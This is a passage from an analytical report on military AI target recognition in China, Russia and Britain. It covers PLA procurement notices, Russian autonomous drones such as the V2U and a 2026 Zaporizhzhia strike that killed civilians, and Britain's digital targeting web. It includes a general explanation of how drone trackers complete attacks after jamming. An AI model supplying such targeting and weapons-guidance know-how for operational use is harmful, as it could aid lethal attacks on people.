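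The 2,090 notices that include a price add up to only $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each on average. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's contract for labelling images is worth more than that total. China's total spending on military AI is almost certainly much higher, so the comparison mainly shows how little of it appears in public notices. The number of notices grew from 1,039 between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, though this could reflect more publishing as well as more buying.

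### What the PLA wants its software to recognise

Most of the targeting requests are for finding, fixing and tracking targets, the first three steps of the kill chain. A few are for damage assessment, such as software that measures damage to buildings from panoramic drone pictures.

Tracking ships is a clear priority because the PLA Navy would have to do it in any invasion of Taiwan. Several PLA buyers wanted software that follows ships by combining data from sensors in different places. Many also wanted models of normal sea traffic, built from the position signals that most ships broadcast for safety. Knowing the normal traffic helps even when a warship switches its signal off, because an analyst can look more closely wherever a radar satellite detects a large ship but none is broadcasting.

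Buyers also made many requests for finding things underwater. They asked for software to recognise submarines from sonar recordings, help torpedoes home in on their targets, and build three-dimensional images of small underwater objects. They also wanted a great deal of data about the sea, including background noise, salinity and temperature at different depths. One buyer wanted a worldwide analysis system that would use satellite measurements of sea-surface height and temperature.

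Such data could be as valuable as the recognition software. Sound travels differently in different seas and seasons, and better maps of the water would let the PLA correct for this, or at least know when to distrust a result. The maps would also be useful for fishing and weather forecasting. Probasco and colleagues couldn't tell the purpose of each request, and assumed it was military because the PLA was the buyer.

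The PLA is trying to fix a real weakness in undersea warfare. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, a CSIS study of the PLA's readiness for war, call submarine and anti-submarine warfare its navy's "Achilles' heel" and say the navy is concentrating on improvement. They drew partly on interviews with military operators from the United States, Japan, Taiwan and other places who had dealt with the PLA directly. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission seems to take the effort seriously, since its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's efforts to narrow the American advantage undersea.

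On land, one buyer asked for better "target recognition and de-camouflaging of camouflaged personnel". Others wanted software to remove background clutter from sensor data or help missiles tell targets from clutter. An analyst can reject a false alert on a screen, but it may be impossible to correct a missile that picks the wrong object in its last seconds of flight.

PLA buyers also sought algorithms to work out a satellite's orbit, its orientation and whether it had changed course unexpectedly. They wanted satellites in low orbits to be able to observe those in higher ones. These requests were shorter and vaguer than the PLA's others. "Algorithm" may sometimes have meant ordinary orbital mechanics rather than AI, and the Chinese term for "target detection" can also mean harmless object detection.

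The most ambitious requests involve fusion, combining data from several sensors into one picture. Probasco and colleagues found three levels of difficulty. At the lowest, software sharpens a weak signal from one sensor. At the middle, it combines several sensors to locate and identify an object. At the highest, it merges optical, infrared, radar and other data, including images from foreign-owned satellites, to follow many moving objects, such as a drone swarm.

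Fusion is difficult partly because the sensors rarely observe the same place at the same time. If a radar satellite detects a ship at 10:00 and an optical satellite detects one at 10:20, a ship sailing at 20 knots will have moved about 12 kilometres in between. The software has to determine whether the two observations are of the same ship, and in a busy sea lane several ships could match. If it makes the wrong match, it attaches a confident identification to the wrong vessel.

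Requests for systems to guard military bases are among the few with precise performance targets. Buyers asked for cameras that could detect a person or small drone more than three kilometres away, follow at least 350 vehicles at once, or identify a face turned 60 degrees to the side with up to 97% accuracy. China is a leader in face recognition, so its companies may well be able to meet such targets. But the requests don't show that any system has met them, and recognising a face at a base's entrance is much easier than recognising a warship that is trying to hide.

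### Small budgets and short deadlines

Many of the requests had small budgets and required delivery within three to six months. Probasco and colleagues think this points to experiments and prototypes. The PLA may be trying many ideas cheaply, with low expectations for each, to learn quickly which ones work.

This explanation seems plausible for new recognition software. A supplier could adapt an existing detector to a new camera in six months, but it would struggle to collect and label thousands of images of American warships from scratch in that time. Unless the PLA provided the data, the product would remain a prototype. Other orders, such as a base's purchase of face-recognition cameras, may simply be for finished commercial products.

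The pace is not unusual. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps improved the Maven Smart System in 90-day cycles, and the Pentagon gave its seven AI projects six months to produce a first demonstration. Outsiders know that the corps used the results, but they don't know whether any proposal made in response to the Chinese requests led to a working system.

The studies also include no classified documents, and Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons. The PLA published the requests partly to reach companies outside the traditional defence industry, so the sample probably overrepresents what those companies can supply, such as software and cameras, and underrepresents missile components. Others can't easily check the findings, because the requests are no longer online and the researchers withheld the references due to the documents' sensitivity.

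Leaving out secret programmes makes China look less advanced than it is, while counting requests that produced nothing makes it look more advanced. There is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

### DeepSeek in PLA tenders

The PLA also asks for some language models by name, including those of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, refers to dozens of PLA tenders for tools built on DeepSeek models. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes several such tenders from 2025.

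In August of that year, a PLA unit requested a DeepSeek-based system for translation, answering questions, analysing flight paths and comparing images. Comparing two images of an airfield could reveal which aircraft had left. It is unclear from the wording whether DeepSeek's model or a separate vision model would compare the images. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of uncrewed vehicles.

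In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for equipment to run DeepSeek and Alibaba models for a purpose closer to target recognition. It planned to use them in research on electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, which presumably means how objects appear to radar and heat sensors. If the research succeeded, the laboratory might be able to simulate images of targets from angles it had never photographed. That could reduce the loss of accuracy that Shaya measured at unfamiliar angles.

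DeepSeek publishes its models for others to download, so the PLA can use them without the company's help. A tender that names DeepSeek therefore doesn't show that the company took part or that a unit is using the model. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that public tenders don't support comprehensive claims about adoption but, somewhat inconsistently, also write that the PLA "is deploying" these models in arguing for tighter limits on chip exports.

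Chinese military researchers have also reportedly used American models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, to train AI systems for defence (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Reuters).

### Drones, a frigate and satellites

Some evidence suggests that China has moved beyond requesting systems to testing them. In January 2026 a PLA institution tested a drone swarm in which one soldier supervised about 200 drones, according to Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026). The test fits an interest shown in a request from 2023 or 2024, which sought simultaneous control of more than 80 aircraft over distances of more than 200 miles.

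The evidence for the test is a broadcast on Chinese state television, which had a strong incentive to show it going well. The number of drones per soldier is also weak evidence of how well the drones recognize targets. Two hundred drones can fly in formation without identifying anything, and a soldier who had to check one possible target from each would face 200 decisions. Better evidence would include how many targets the drones found, how many they misidentified, and how they performed when their radio links were jammed. One analyst in Taiwan nevertheless thinks China may have overtaken the United States in AI for drone swarms.

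An official Chinese military website announced in March 2026 that the navy is adding an AI algorithm to the frigate *Qinzhou* to cover blind spots in its air defences. It cited experts who ranked the ship among the most advanced frigates in service. The claim about the algorithm, too, comes only from the Chinese government.

The most relevant evidence on target recognition comes from American intelligence. The Pentagon says the PLA is "investing in and fielding" new satellite technology, including automated detection and tracking from low orbit. This is probably the nearest Chinese equivalent to Maven's satellite work that an official source has described. The Pentagon's wording leaves unclear which technology already works and which the PLA is still paying to develop, and the Pentagon gives no accuracy figures.

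A Pentagon report says China had more than 359 intelligence and surveillance satellites in January 2024. Elsewhere, the same report says China launched 67 in 2024, bringing the total to more than 500, which doesn't add up unless the two counts use different definitions. More than 100 of the satellites belong to a single imaging constellation, Jilin-1. Having more satellites lets China observe the same ship more often.

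### Linking sensors to missiles

Those gaps matter because China wants to hit moving ships at long range. The Pentagon lists a range of 3,000 to 4,000 kilometres for the DF-26, a missile that can attack ships. An aircraft carrier moving at 30 knots covers about 28 kilometres in half an hour, so a position that was exact at launch may be useless when the missile arrives. The network has to find the carrier, tell it apart from tankers and container ships, track it, and send corrections to the missile in flight.

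China has been building the parts of such a network for years, including satellites, patrol ships, radar aircraft and land-based radars that can probably detect ships and aircraft far beyond the horizon. The Pentagon judged that in 2024 Chinese strikes would probably be effective up to 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles (about 2,800 to 3,700 kilometres) from the mainland, and could seriously challenge US forces if China could launch enough of them. The PLA has a full-size outline of an American carrier on a range in the Taklamakan Desert, which a commercial satellite photographed in January 2024. This fixed target is good for testing a missile's aim, but much less useful for testing whether the network can find a ship at sea.

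Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, warned at a US defence conference in December 2026 that this work had sped up. *China’s Surging AI-Fueled ‘Kill Web’ Battle Networks* (Trevithick, 2026) reports him saying that China was creating its own version of the Joint Fires Network, the Pentagon's battle-management platform, and had added AI over the past year "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined". Asked on the same panel where the PLA had advanced most in five years, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink began by saying the list was probably pretty long.

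Rounds's committees receive classified briefings, so his warning deserves some weight. But he gave no figures on speed, accuracy or the number of connected weapons, and did not say which parts of the network recognise targets. Horacio Rozanski, who also stressed the importance of AI for such networks, runs Booz Allen, a defence contractor that specialises in AI.

A month earlier, Jones and colleagues had warned that the PLA could face serious difficulty in wartime with dynamic targeting, which means quickly identifying, striking and assessing targets that nobody had planned for. PLA units also have two leaders, a military commander and a political commissar, and the researchers expect this to cause disagreement and delay in combat.

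Rounds and Jones's team could both be right, because Rounds was talking about how fast the network is improving and Jones's team was describing how the whole force might perform in a war. Faster software could get a carrier's position to a headquarters within minutes, but two leaders could still lose the advantage by arguing over whether to fire. The PLA would do best against targets it has studied in peacetime, such as air bases and ports, and worse against ships that keep moving.

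### Doubts inside China

Chinese experts are often more cautious than American politicians in assessing China's progress. Sophie Wushuang Yi, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Defense News that China's open academic literature is "frank" that the country cannot, for now, close the overall gap with the United States in military AI. Yi also described the official Chinese attitude to military AI as cautious. Academics who publish openly may not know about secret programmes, but they have little obvious reason to understate China's progress.

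According to the Pentagon, senior party and military leaders are keenly aware that China has not fought a war in decades and has never used its present equipment or command structure in one. The PLA tries to compensate with war games, simulations and units that imitate American equipment and tactics, and it studies both sides of the war in Ukraine.

China's limited combat experience restricts some kinds of training data for recognition software more than others. China can photograph American destroyers in peacetime, from satellites and its own ships, and train software on the pictures. It has much less material on how an enemy hides, uses decoys and jams sensors under fire, or on what targets look like after a hit. The American detectors struggled with damaged tanks in Ukraine even though the United States had far more recent experience of war.

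Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA values decision-support systems partly because they could make up for weaknesses that it sees in its officer corps. But these systems depend on a capable person to catch their mistakes. Officers may hesitate to overrule software that their superiors introduced out of distrust in officers' judgement, and those who have never been in combat have less experience to help them recognise a bad suggestion. The researchers warn that relying too heavily on such systems could increase the risk of miscalculation and escalation.

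Some of the PLA's purchases suggest that it worries about reliability too. McFaul and colleagues found a contract with Beijing Jiaotong University for software to analyse uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error. They think its likely purpose is to test how robust certain systems are. Tsinghua University won a contract to generate virtual targets meant to fool the AI on drones, which could show developers where their recognition software fails. Chinese scholars also often write that military networks are hard to keep secure in peace or war. This is a serious problem for the PLA because it plans to send all its sensor data through one network, and an enemy could cut off that data without attacking the recognition software itself.

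## What does Russia use in its war against Ukraine?

Russia uses its recognition software in war every day, while China has no recent war in which to test its own. When a Russian drone crashes without exploding, Ukrainian engineers can open it, identify the parts and sometimes read the software. Ukraine's military intelligence agency lists the parts in an online database. The agency campaigns for tighter sanctions, so it has a reason to stress foreign components, but outsiders can at least check a photograph of a circuit board. Ukrainian officials' claims about what a drone's software can do are much harder to check.

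Announcements by Russian companies are a worse guide to what Russia uses. In 2021 Kronshtadt, a maker of large military drones, claimed that AI was already helping the operators of its Orion drone. It also promoted an uncrewed combat aircraft that would direct a swarm of up to ten smaller drones. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a CSIS study based partly on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, found no public evidence that such a swarm had ever reached the battlefield. Ukrainian specialists who took downed Orions apart found many ordinary American parts but not the advanced computers that onboard AI usually needs. By August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

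### How a drone finishes an attack after jamming

Most small attack drones send video to an operator, who steers them by radio. Jamming tends to be worst near the target, where the defenders keep their jammers, so many drones lose contact in the last few hundred metres. Onboard software lets the drone finish the attack anyway.

The operator marks an object in the video, or the software picks one. The drone's computer stores what the object looks like. In each new frame, it searches near the object's last position for the best match and measures how far that match is from the centre of the picture. The autopilot then turns the drone to reduce that distance. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds, so a camera taking 25 frames a second allows about 270 corrections, all without a radio link.

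The tracker can follow a patch of contrasting pixels without identifying the object as a tank or a tractor. If smoke hides the target or another vehicle passes in front, the tracker may follow something else that matches the patch better. Some drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, but the cable's weight reduces the amount of explosives they can carry.

Tracking is therefore a much smaller step than recognising a type of target, or choosing which target to hit. Russian weapons differ in how much of this they automate:

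| Weapon | Recognition | Tracking | Target choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet | Automated, according to its maker | Automated when the operator switches it on | Operator |
| Molniya, mass-produced version | None | Automated | Operator |
| Molniya, version tested in 2026 | Automated | Automated | Software, at a place people have set |
| V2U, late 2025 version | Automated | Automated | Probably software |
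| Geran-2, MS series | Probably automated | Probably automated | Possibly software |
| S-71M missile | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### The Lancet and the Molniya

The Lancet, made by ZALA Aero, is a loitering munition, a drone that can circle before crashing into its target. Usually, a separate reconnaissance drone finds a target, and people at a ground station select it and send its coordinates and picture to the Lancet. One operator told a Russian interviewer that an AI feature called "Ira" can take over in the final approach. Bondar traced the name to IRRA, software that ZALA's civilian drones use to spot fires and faults in energy infrastructure.

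ZALA has publicized Lancet strikes on fast Ukrainian naval drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one strike thought the flight path looked more like a human pilot's than a computer's. Stephen Bryen, a former Pentagon official, wrote in Asia Times that the Lancet uses older Nvidia chips. The Ukrainian database lists one such chip, a Jetson TX2, in a ZALA reconnaissance drone.

The Molniya is much cruder. Volunteers designed it in garages out of foam and plywood, and it first appeared in combat around May 2024. The state then paid for mass production. The original version reportedly cost about $300, compared with roughly $50,000 for a Lancet. In September 2025, Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets. According to Bondar, every mass-produced Molniya has a basic tracker that locks on to a moving object with strong contrast but cannot tell what the object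 is. So the most common AI on these two drones is probably a tracker with no target recognition.

### The V2U and the Geran

The V2U, a small winged drone, has no such limit. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that it can find and select targets by itself, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025). Its computer is a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia module for AI and video processing, mounted on a Chinese board. It reportedly runs YOLOv5, an object detector that anyone can download and retrain.

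The evidence that V2Us choose their own targets is good but incomplete. The drones Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile network modems, which let operators take manual control through a Ukrainian SIM card (United24 Media, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia's AI-powered V2U strike drone*). Drones recovered that October and November had no modem or other communication link, so nobody could have steered them in flight.

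According to a report from May 2025, seven V2Us left a planned route after coming across a crowd of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. V2Us probably still had modems then, so a person may have ordered the attack. The drone's Jetson computer doesn't prove that it chooses its own targets either, because it also needs a computer to navigate, which it does by comparing its camera view with stored photographs of the terrain. Bondar's judgement that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat seems about right. The suggestion that V2Us recognise one another by markings painted on their wings is, as Bondar acknowledges, inferred from how they fly.

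The Geran-2 is Russia's name for the Shahed-136, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design. Ukrainian forces shot down a new version, the MS series, in June 2025 and found an infrared camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin module inside (Khrystoforov, 2025, *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*). The investigators thought Iran had built this one, possibly with Russian help on the upgrades (Odessa Journal, *Ukrainian Intelligence reveals data on a new Iranian Shahed-136*). Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) describes software that compares objects in view with preloaded models, either to guide the final approach or to select a target. These functions are very different, and no one can tell from a Jetson alone which one a drone performs.

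The S-71M Monochrome, a new air-launched missile, contains the same module. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) says only that the module may indicate the use of AI. The agency also found that some Geran-2s now carry a passive radar seeker, which homes in on signals from Ukrainian air-defence radars and so doesn't depend on a camera.

### The test in Zaporizhzhia

The strongest evidence of automatic target choice comes from Zaporizhzhia, a city in southeastern Ukraine where Russia tested modified Molniyas between May and July 2026. On 6 July one of them crashed into a wall before reaching its destination and exploded, killing three civilians. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reports that people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software would pick the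 exact target, most likely propane tanks.

The drones had cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six that flew that day transmitted no radio signals. The Jetson Orin inside was unencrypted, which Ukrainian experts say let them see its terrain images and code that revealed which kinds of object the software was trained to attack. This evidence fills the gap in the V2U evidence by covering both the lack of a radio link and the target selection. Nvidia confirmed from the newspaper's photographs that the modules in two recovered drones were Jetson Orins. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, points out that the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Only Ukrainian experts have described the code.

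Bondar told the newspaper that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The people who sent the drone had chosen a petrol station in a city as its destination, and it failed to fly around a wall. Nothing in the account suggests that the software mistook a person for a propane tank. It seems a stretch to call the drone semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, because no person picked the object it was supposed to hit, though one could argue that the senders had selected the target and left the software only the aim point.

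### Software for finding and sharing targets

Except on board the drones, people still do most of the target recognition. The best-documented Russian system is Glaz/Groza, a set of programs that connects drone crews to artillery. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* explains how it works. A drone pilot who sees a target puts a crosshair on it and clicks. Glaz extracts the coordinates from the drone's flight data and sends them to a tablet running Groza, which calculates how to aim the guns. When the first shell lands, the pilot marks the impact and Groza corrects the aim.

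Glaz/Groza has cut the time between detecting a target and hitting it from hours to a few minutes, but people still recognize and choose the targets. Unknown developers created it in 2023, some units had pilot versions by early 2024, and it was fairly widespread by August 2025.

In August 2025, Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced Svod, a more ambitious system meant to give commanders a common picture of the battlefield. Field trials were planned for that autumn. Bryen writes that Svod uses a YOLO detector to identify targets in drone video and satellite images, but cites no source. Russia's previous attempt at such a network went into production by 2018, but its unreliable data links and poor resistance to jamming disappointed soldiers.

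Russia also has a standard tool for building recognition models. Platform-GNS, from a state aviation research centre, lets developers prepare data and train and test networks, and is free to defence companies. A special version, Avtomat, identifies ground targets from the air and can run on Russian processors. On the nine-level scale of technology readiness, Russian military writers place the country's computer vision at levels 6 (a tested prototype) to 9 (a system proven in use), and its text analysis at only 1 to 3. These ratings are Russia's own and don't measure how often a detector is right.

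### How the two sides respond to each other

Russia and Ukraine keep changing their equipment in response to each other. The dates below are when each change became visible, which may be months after engineers began work on it.

| Earlier change | Later change | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| V2Us depend on mobile networks, June–July 2025 | V2Us have no modem, October–November 2025 | 3–5 months |
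| Ukraine restricts Russia's use of Starlink on long-range drones, February 2026 | Russia tests Molniyas without antennas, May 2026 | 3 months |
| Ukraine sends piloted interceptor drones against Shaheds, August 2025 | Ukraine publishes details of Russia's jet-powered Geran-4, May 2026 | 9 months |
| Ukraine reportedly tests fully autonomous drones, mid-2024 | Russia uses V2Us in combat, by May 2025 | About a year |

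The first case is the clearest, because removing the modem left Ukraine with no control signal to jam. The Starlink case is less certain. *How Ukraine is driving doctrinal change in modern warfare* dates the restriction to February, and losing satellite links would give Russia a good reason to want a drone that doesn't need them. But Russia had already built V2Us without links the previous autumn, so it would probably have tried the same with the Molniya anyway.

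Ukraine's interceptor drones first relied on human pilots and have since gained AI. By June 2026, AI-driven systems had destroyed dozens of Russian drones, according to a New York Times article that JL (2026) reposted in *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier*. Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 attack drone can fly at up to 500 km/h (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's defence intelligence reveals Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 OWA UAV components*), which leaves interceptors less time to catch it. Speed also helps against guns and missiles, so Russia may not have added the jet engine mainly because of interceptors. By June 2025, Russia was also training its V2U attack drones to dodge Ukrainian anti-aircraft drones, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025).

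Both armies in the last row faced heavy jamming, so they may have reached the same idea separately rather than one copying the other. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a claim that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight near the town of Chasiv Yar. The claim surfaced only in June 2026, and nobody has confirmed it. Ukraine is now testing drones that select their own targets in Crimea.

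Russia's software for whole units changes more slowly. In early 2025, Russian military scholars estimated that their forces were one and a half to two years behind Ukraine, which had its own Delta system and was getting target information from Maven. CSIS concludes that Russia often lags in developing new ideas but quickly spreads whatever works.

### New organizations and official goals

Russia spreads its new tools through training. In August 2024 the defence ministry set up Rubicon, an elite drone unit whose members fight and teach. Ukrainian units noticed that Rubicon's crews targeted the antennas and satellite terminals that Ukrainian drone pilots depend on. In December 2024 Belousov announced a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, nearly two years before Hegseth announced the American Autonomous Warfare Command. Russia formally established its branch in 2025 and may open an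 academy for it in 2027.

Russia's national AI strategy names the United States and China as leaders and focuses on applying existing AI rather than matching their most advanced models. By 2030 the government wants to raise the country's computing capacity from 0.073 to 1 exaflop (a billion billion calculations per second) and train 15,500 AI specialists a year, up from 3,048 in 2022. In February 2026 President Putin created an AI commission that includes the defence minister and the head of the FSB security service. A draft law published the next month would exempt defence from its rules on AI, which fits Russia's resistance to binding limits on autonomous weapons.

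Putin also said in November 2025 that defence must rely only on AI developed in Russia. The recovered equipment is far from meeting this requirement. Russian military developers adapt YOLO, the American Llama, the French Mistral and the Chinese Qwen, and the drones that select targets run on Nvidia modules.

### Foreign parts, combat data and numbers

Bondar examined 705 processors, memory units and sensors that could support AI, all listed in the Ukrainian database. Companies with headquarters in the United States made more than half of them, including 57% of the processors, while Chinese companies made less than 9%. The count includes every processor that could in theory run AI, and many probably do simpler jobs. It also doesn't show how many drones used each component.

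But Russia depends heavily on China. Most of the V2U's other parts are Chinese, including its motor and satellite-navigation module, and Western chips reach Russia mainly through China despite sanctions. Nvidia doesn't sell the Jetson Orin in Russia but says resellers offer it widely. So sanctions have made these parts harder to get but haven't stopped the supply, and the Ukrainian agency thinks Russia still can't fully replace them with its own.

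Other weaknesses are harder to fix with money. Technical specialists and many foreign technology companies have left the country since 2022. Some contract soldiers get only three weeks of training before they fight. Russian units use incompatible radios on crowded frequencies and regularly jam their own drones. For years they also relied on civilian apps, one of which circulated in early 2025 with spyware that revealed its users' locations. Poor communications make it harder to combine reconnaissance data, but they are also a reason to run recognition software on the drone itself.

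Ruzic (2026) argues in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* that such constraints push America's adversaries towards more lethal choices than Western procurement allows. The Molniya fits this argument well. But Kronshtadt faced the same sanctions and produced little, so willingness to back a cheap design that soldiers had already tried seems to matter at least as much as scarcity.

Russia does, however, have a lot of combat data. A senior officer says its forces hit about 300 targets a day and that drones carry out up to 80% of fire missions. In mid-2025 Belousov ordered a database of drone strikes. It links each video to the pilot's personal number to prevent false claims, and it supplies training material for AI. The database probably contains many pictures of damaged vehicles, which gave the American detectors trouble, and of Western equipment used by Ukraine. It will be less useful in a war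 at sea or in a different landscape.

Russia's data and volume have not given it a lasting advantage over Ukraine, which has plenty of both. Russia is still expanding its drone operations. In CNAS (2026), Samuel Bendett, a specialist on Russian drones, analyzes satellite images of a large new launch base for jet-powered drones. But Defense One's *How Ukraine won the first great robot war* (2026) describes Ukraine retaking territory that summer with the help of drones and ground robots.

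Russia's ability to mass-produce drones that choose their own targets depends partly on the price of computing modules such as the Jetson Orin, which costs a few hundred dollars, about as much as an entire early Molniya. At the September 2025 launch rate, Russia would need to buy more than 26,000 modules a year through resellers to put one in every Molniya-2.

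## What is Britain building, and how far does it depend on the United States?

Britain is building a network called the digital targeting web, which should let one part of its armed forces strike a target that another part has found. Like the Maven Smart System, it is a decision-support system. The Ministry of Defence wants to build it by connecting systems that the Army, Royal Navy and Royal Air Force already have or are developing. Some of the connecting software will come from Palantir, the American company behind Maven.

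Britain publishes more about its military contracts than China or Russia does, so outsiders can track its spending on them fairly well. They know much less about how well the software works. Britain has not used the targeting web in a war, and no accuracy figures for its target recognition appear to be public.

### What the web should connect

The plan comes from the Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, which set long-term priorities for the armed forces. The review divided the web into sensors, "deciders" and "effectors". General Sir Richard Barrons, who co-wrote it, told the Commons Defence Committee in July 2026 that a sensor could be anything from a satellite to a mobile phone. Deciders are commanders and their staff, and an effector is whatever acts on the target, such as a gun, a missile or a cyberattack. Barrons said AI would manage the data, rank the targets and allocate them to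 weapons, "supervised by clever people". The campaign group Drone Wars UK quotes his evidence in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*.

POST, Parliament's science and technology office, gives an example. A ground radar detects a suspected tank. The web shows a commander that a reconnaissance drone is nearby, the drone confirms the tank's position, and the software proposes the best-placed weapon. This is easiest if the radar, drone and gun all belong to the Army. If the best-placed weapon is on an RAF jet, the jet needs the Army's data in a form it can use, which the web is meant to provide.

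The government first announced "more than £1 billion" for the web in *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities*, while its own summary, *The Strategic Defence Review 2025 two pager* (2025), made it "up to £1bn". The sum grew in June 2026, when ministers published the UK government's *The Defence Investment Plan*:

| Item | Planned spending, 2026/27 to 2029/30 |
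|---|---|
| Digital Backbone, the networks and cloud services under the web | £5.5 billion |
| Digital targeting web | £1.8 billion |
| Taskforce RAID, which rushes AI to the forces | £100 million |
| Project Frontier and related work, mainly decision-support software | £100 million |
| AI to help land commanders decide | £80 million |
| AI for underwater surveillance data | £20 million |

The last four rows add up to only £300 million. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) gives a figure of over £5 billion for military AI, which presumably includes larger programmes in which AI is only one part. The web's budget averages £450 million a year, or roughly $600 million. For 2027 alone, the Pentagon wants $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and its companion platform. Britain is clearly working on a smaller scale, although the two budgets don't cover the same things.

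### Is it on schedule?

The government promised a first version in 2026 and delivery of the web in 2027. But anything delivered in 2027 will be partial, because the investment plan schedules "full operating capability" for between 2030 and 2035. The web and the Backbone are to receive at least another £17 billion in those years.

Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the Commando Force tested the first version in Norway and that the Army used it during Exercise Arrcade Strike in May 2026. A basic version of the secret-level cloud that is supposed to be the web's foundation was due later that year.

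The most recent independent assessment is *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published in November 2026 by RUSI, a London defence think tank. RUSI thinks the web has strong foundations but has not yet fully put its ambitions into practice. It recommends giving the web's leaders more authority over budgets, publishing common technical standards, and testing the connections at a realistic scale. Published standards matter because a company can't build a compatible sensor until it knows what format the web will accept.

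The Backbone is a bigger worry. It has to bring together 11 sets of digital services, and POST reports that delivery is behind schedule. In December 2025, Brigadier Jamie Balfour, the ministry's head of digital strategy, called the forces' data and network "exceptionally vulnerable", as Rozouvan reported in *UK MoD overhauling digital strategy amid concerns over 'exceptionally vulnerable' networks*. An enemy could do far more damage inside a network that connects every sensor to every weapon than inside one that serves a single regiment.

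British defence projects are also usually slow. Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) puts the average time to buy anything worth more than £20 million at 6.5 years. The investment plan was late too, and in March 2026 witnesses told the Defence Committee how the delay was affecting industry. Matthew Savill of RUSI called the plan's emphasis on uncrewed systems "a bold bet on technological solutions with no margin for error" (RUSI's *Britain hopes drones will help it escape its defence-budget bind* (2026)). Since then, Andy Burnham has replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and Wes Streeting has become the third defence secretary of the year.

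### Asgard, the Army's part

The British Army has shown the most progress publicly. Its Project Asgard connects drones and other sensors to artillery, tanks and rockets, and uses AI to help commanders find targets and strike them sooner. Soldiers took a prototype to Estonia in 2025 for Exercise Hedgehog, a NATO exercise near the Russian border. The Army plans to keep upgrading the system in small steps beyond 2026.

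Ministers and officers promise faster strikes at longer range, but POST's description of the Estonian test gives no measured time from detection to strike. The figure usually quoted for Asgard, making the Army "ten times more lethal", is a goal. If it means destroying ten times as many targets, the Army will need far more shells and drones as well as better software. The investment plan includes £400 million for cheap expendable weapons and uncrewed systems.

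An exercise also can't show much about recognition. The organisers know where every vehicle is, so they could measure recall and precision exactly, but the vehicles are friendly and nobody is shooting at the drones. If the Army has such measurements from Estonia, it has not publicised them widely.

Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* lists 26 British military AI programmes, including Project Spotter for Defence Intelligence and Startle for the Royal Navy. The Ministry of Defence refuses to describe three RAF projects on the list, called Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon.

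### From risk assessment to approval

The ministry's rules for developing and using AI are in JSP 936, a 2024 directive on "dependable AI". They apply to everything from office software to weapons, and are stricter for projects that could do more harm.

Suppose the Army wants to add a missile-launcher detector to Asgard. The project team first describes what the software is for, who could be hurt if it fails, and how likely and serious the harm would be. It judges the risks against five principles from a 2022 policy: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. For the detector, "understanding" would mean that an operator knows roughly when to distrust an alert, for example in snow.

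The team must then turn these risks into requirements and collect test evidence that the detector meets them. A Responsible AI Senior Officer in each main part of the ministry oversees compliance, and riskier projects need higher-level approval. If the detector forms part of a new weapon or method of warfare, lawyers must also review whether its use could be illegal, as a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires. The assessment must continue once the software is in service.

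This last requirement is the hardest to meet in wartime, when developers have to retrain detectors often and each new version may fail in new ways. If the Army repeats every test after each update, its software will lag behind the battlefield, but if it tests only what the developers think they changed, it may miss a new fault. JSP 936 also leaves each project to decide how much recall or precision is enough, so compliance alone is little evidence of accuracy.

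The government is changing its rules for military AI. In its investment plan, it promised new frameworks for dependable AI and for responsible use. Drone Wars UK reports that ministers have given Taskforce RAID "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls" and that the ministry has replaced its AI ethics panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group. Drone Wars UK opposes the programme and interprets both changes in the worst light. It's unclear whether the exemptions cover any safety and ethics checks or only the purchasing rules.

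### Must a person choose the target?

The 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in selecting and attacking targets. POST describes British policy as "meaningful human control" and says Britain does not currently use lethal autonomous weapons.

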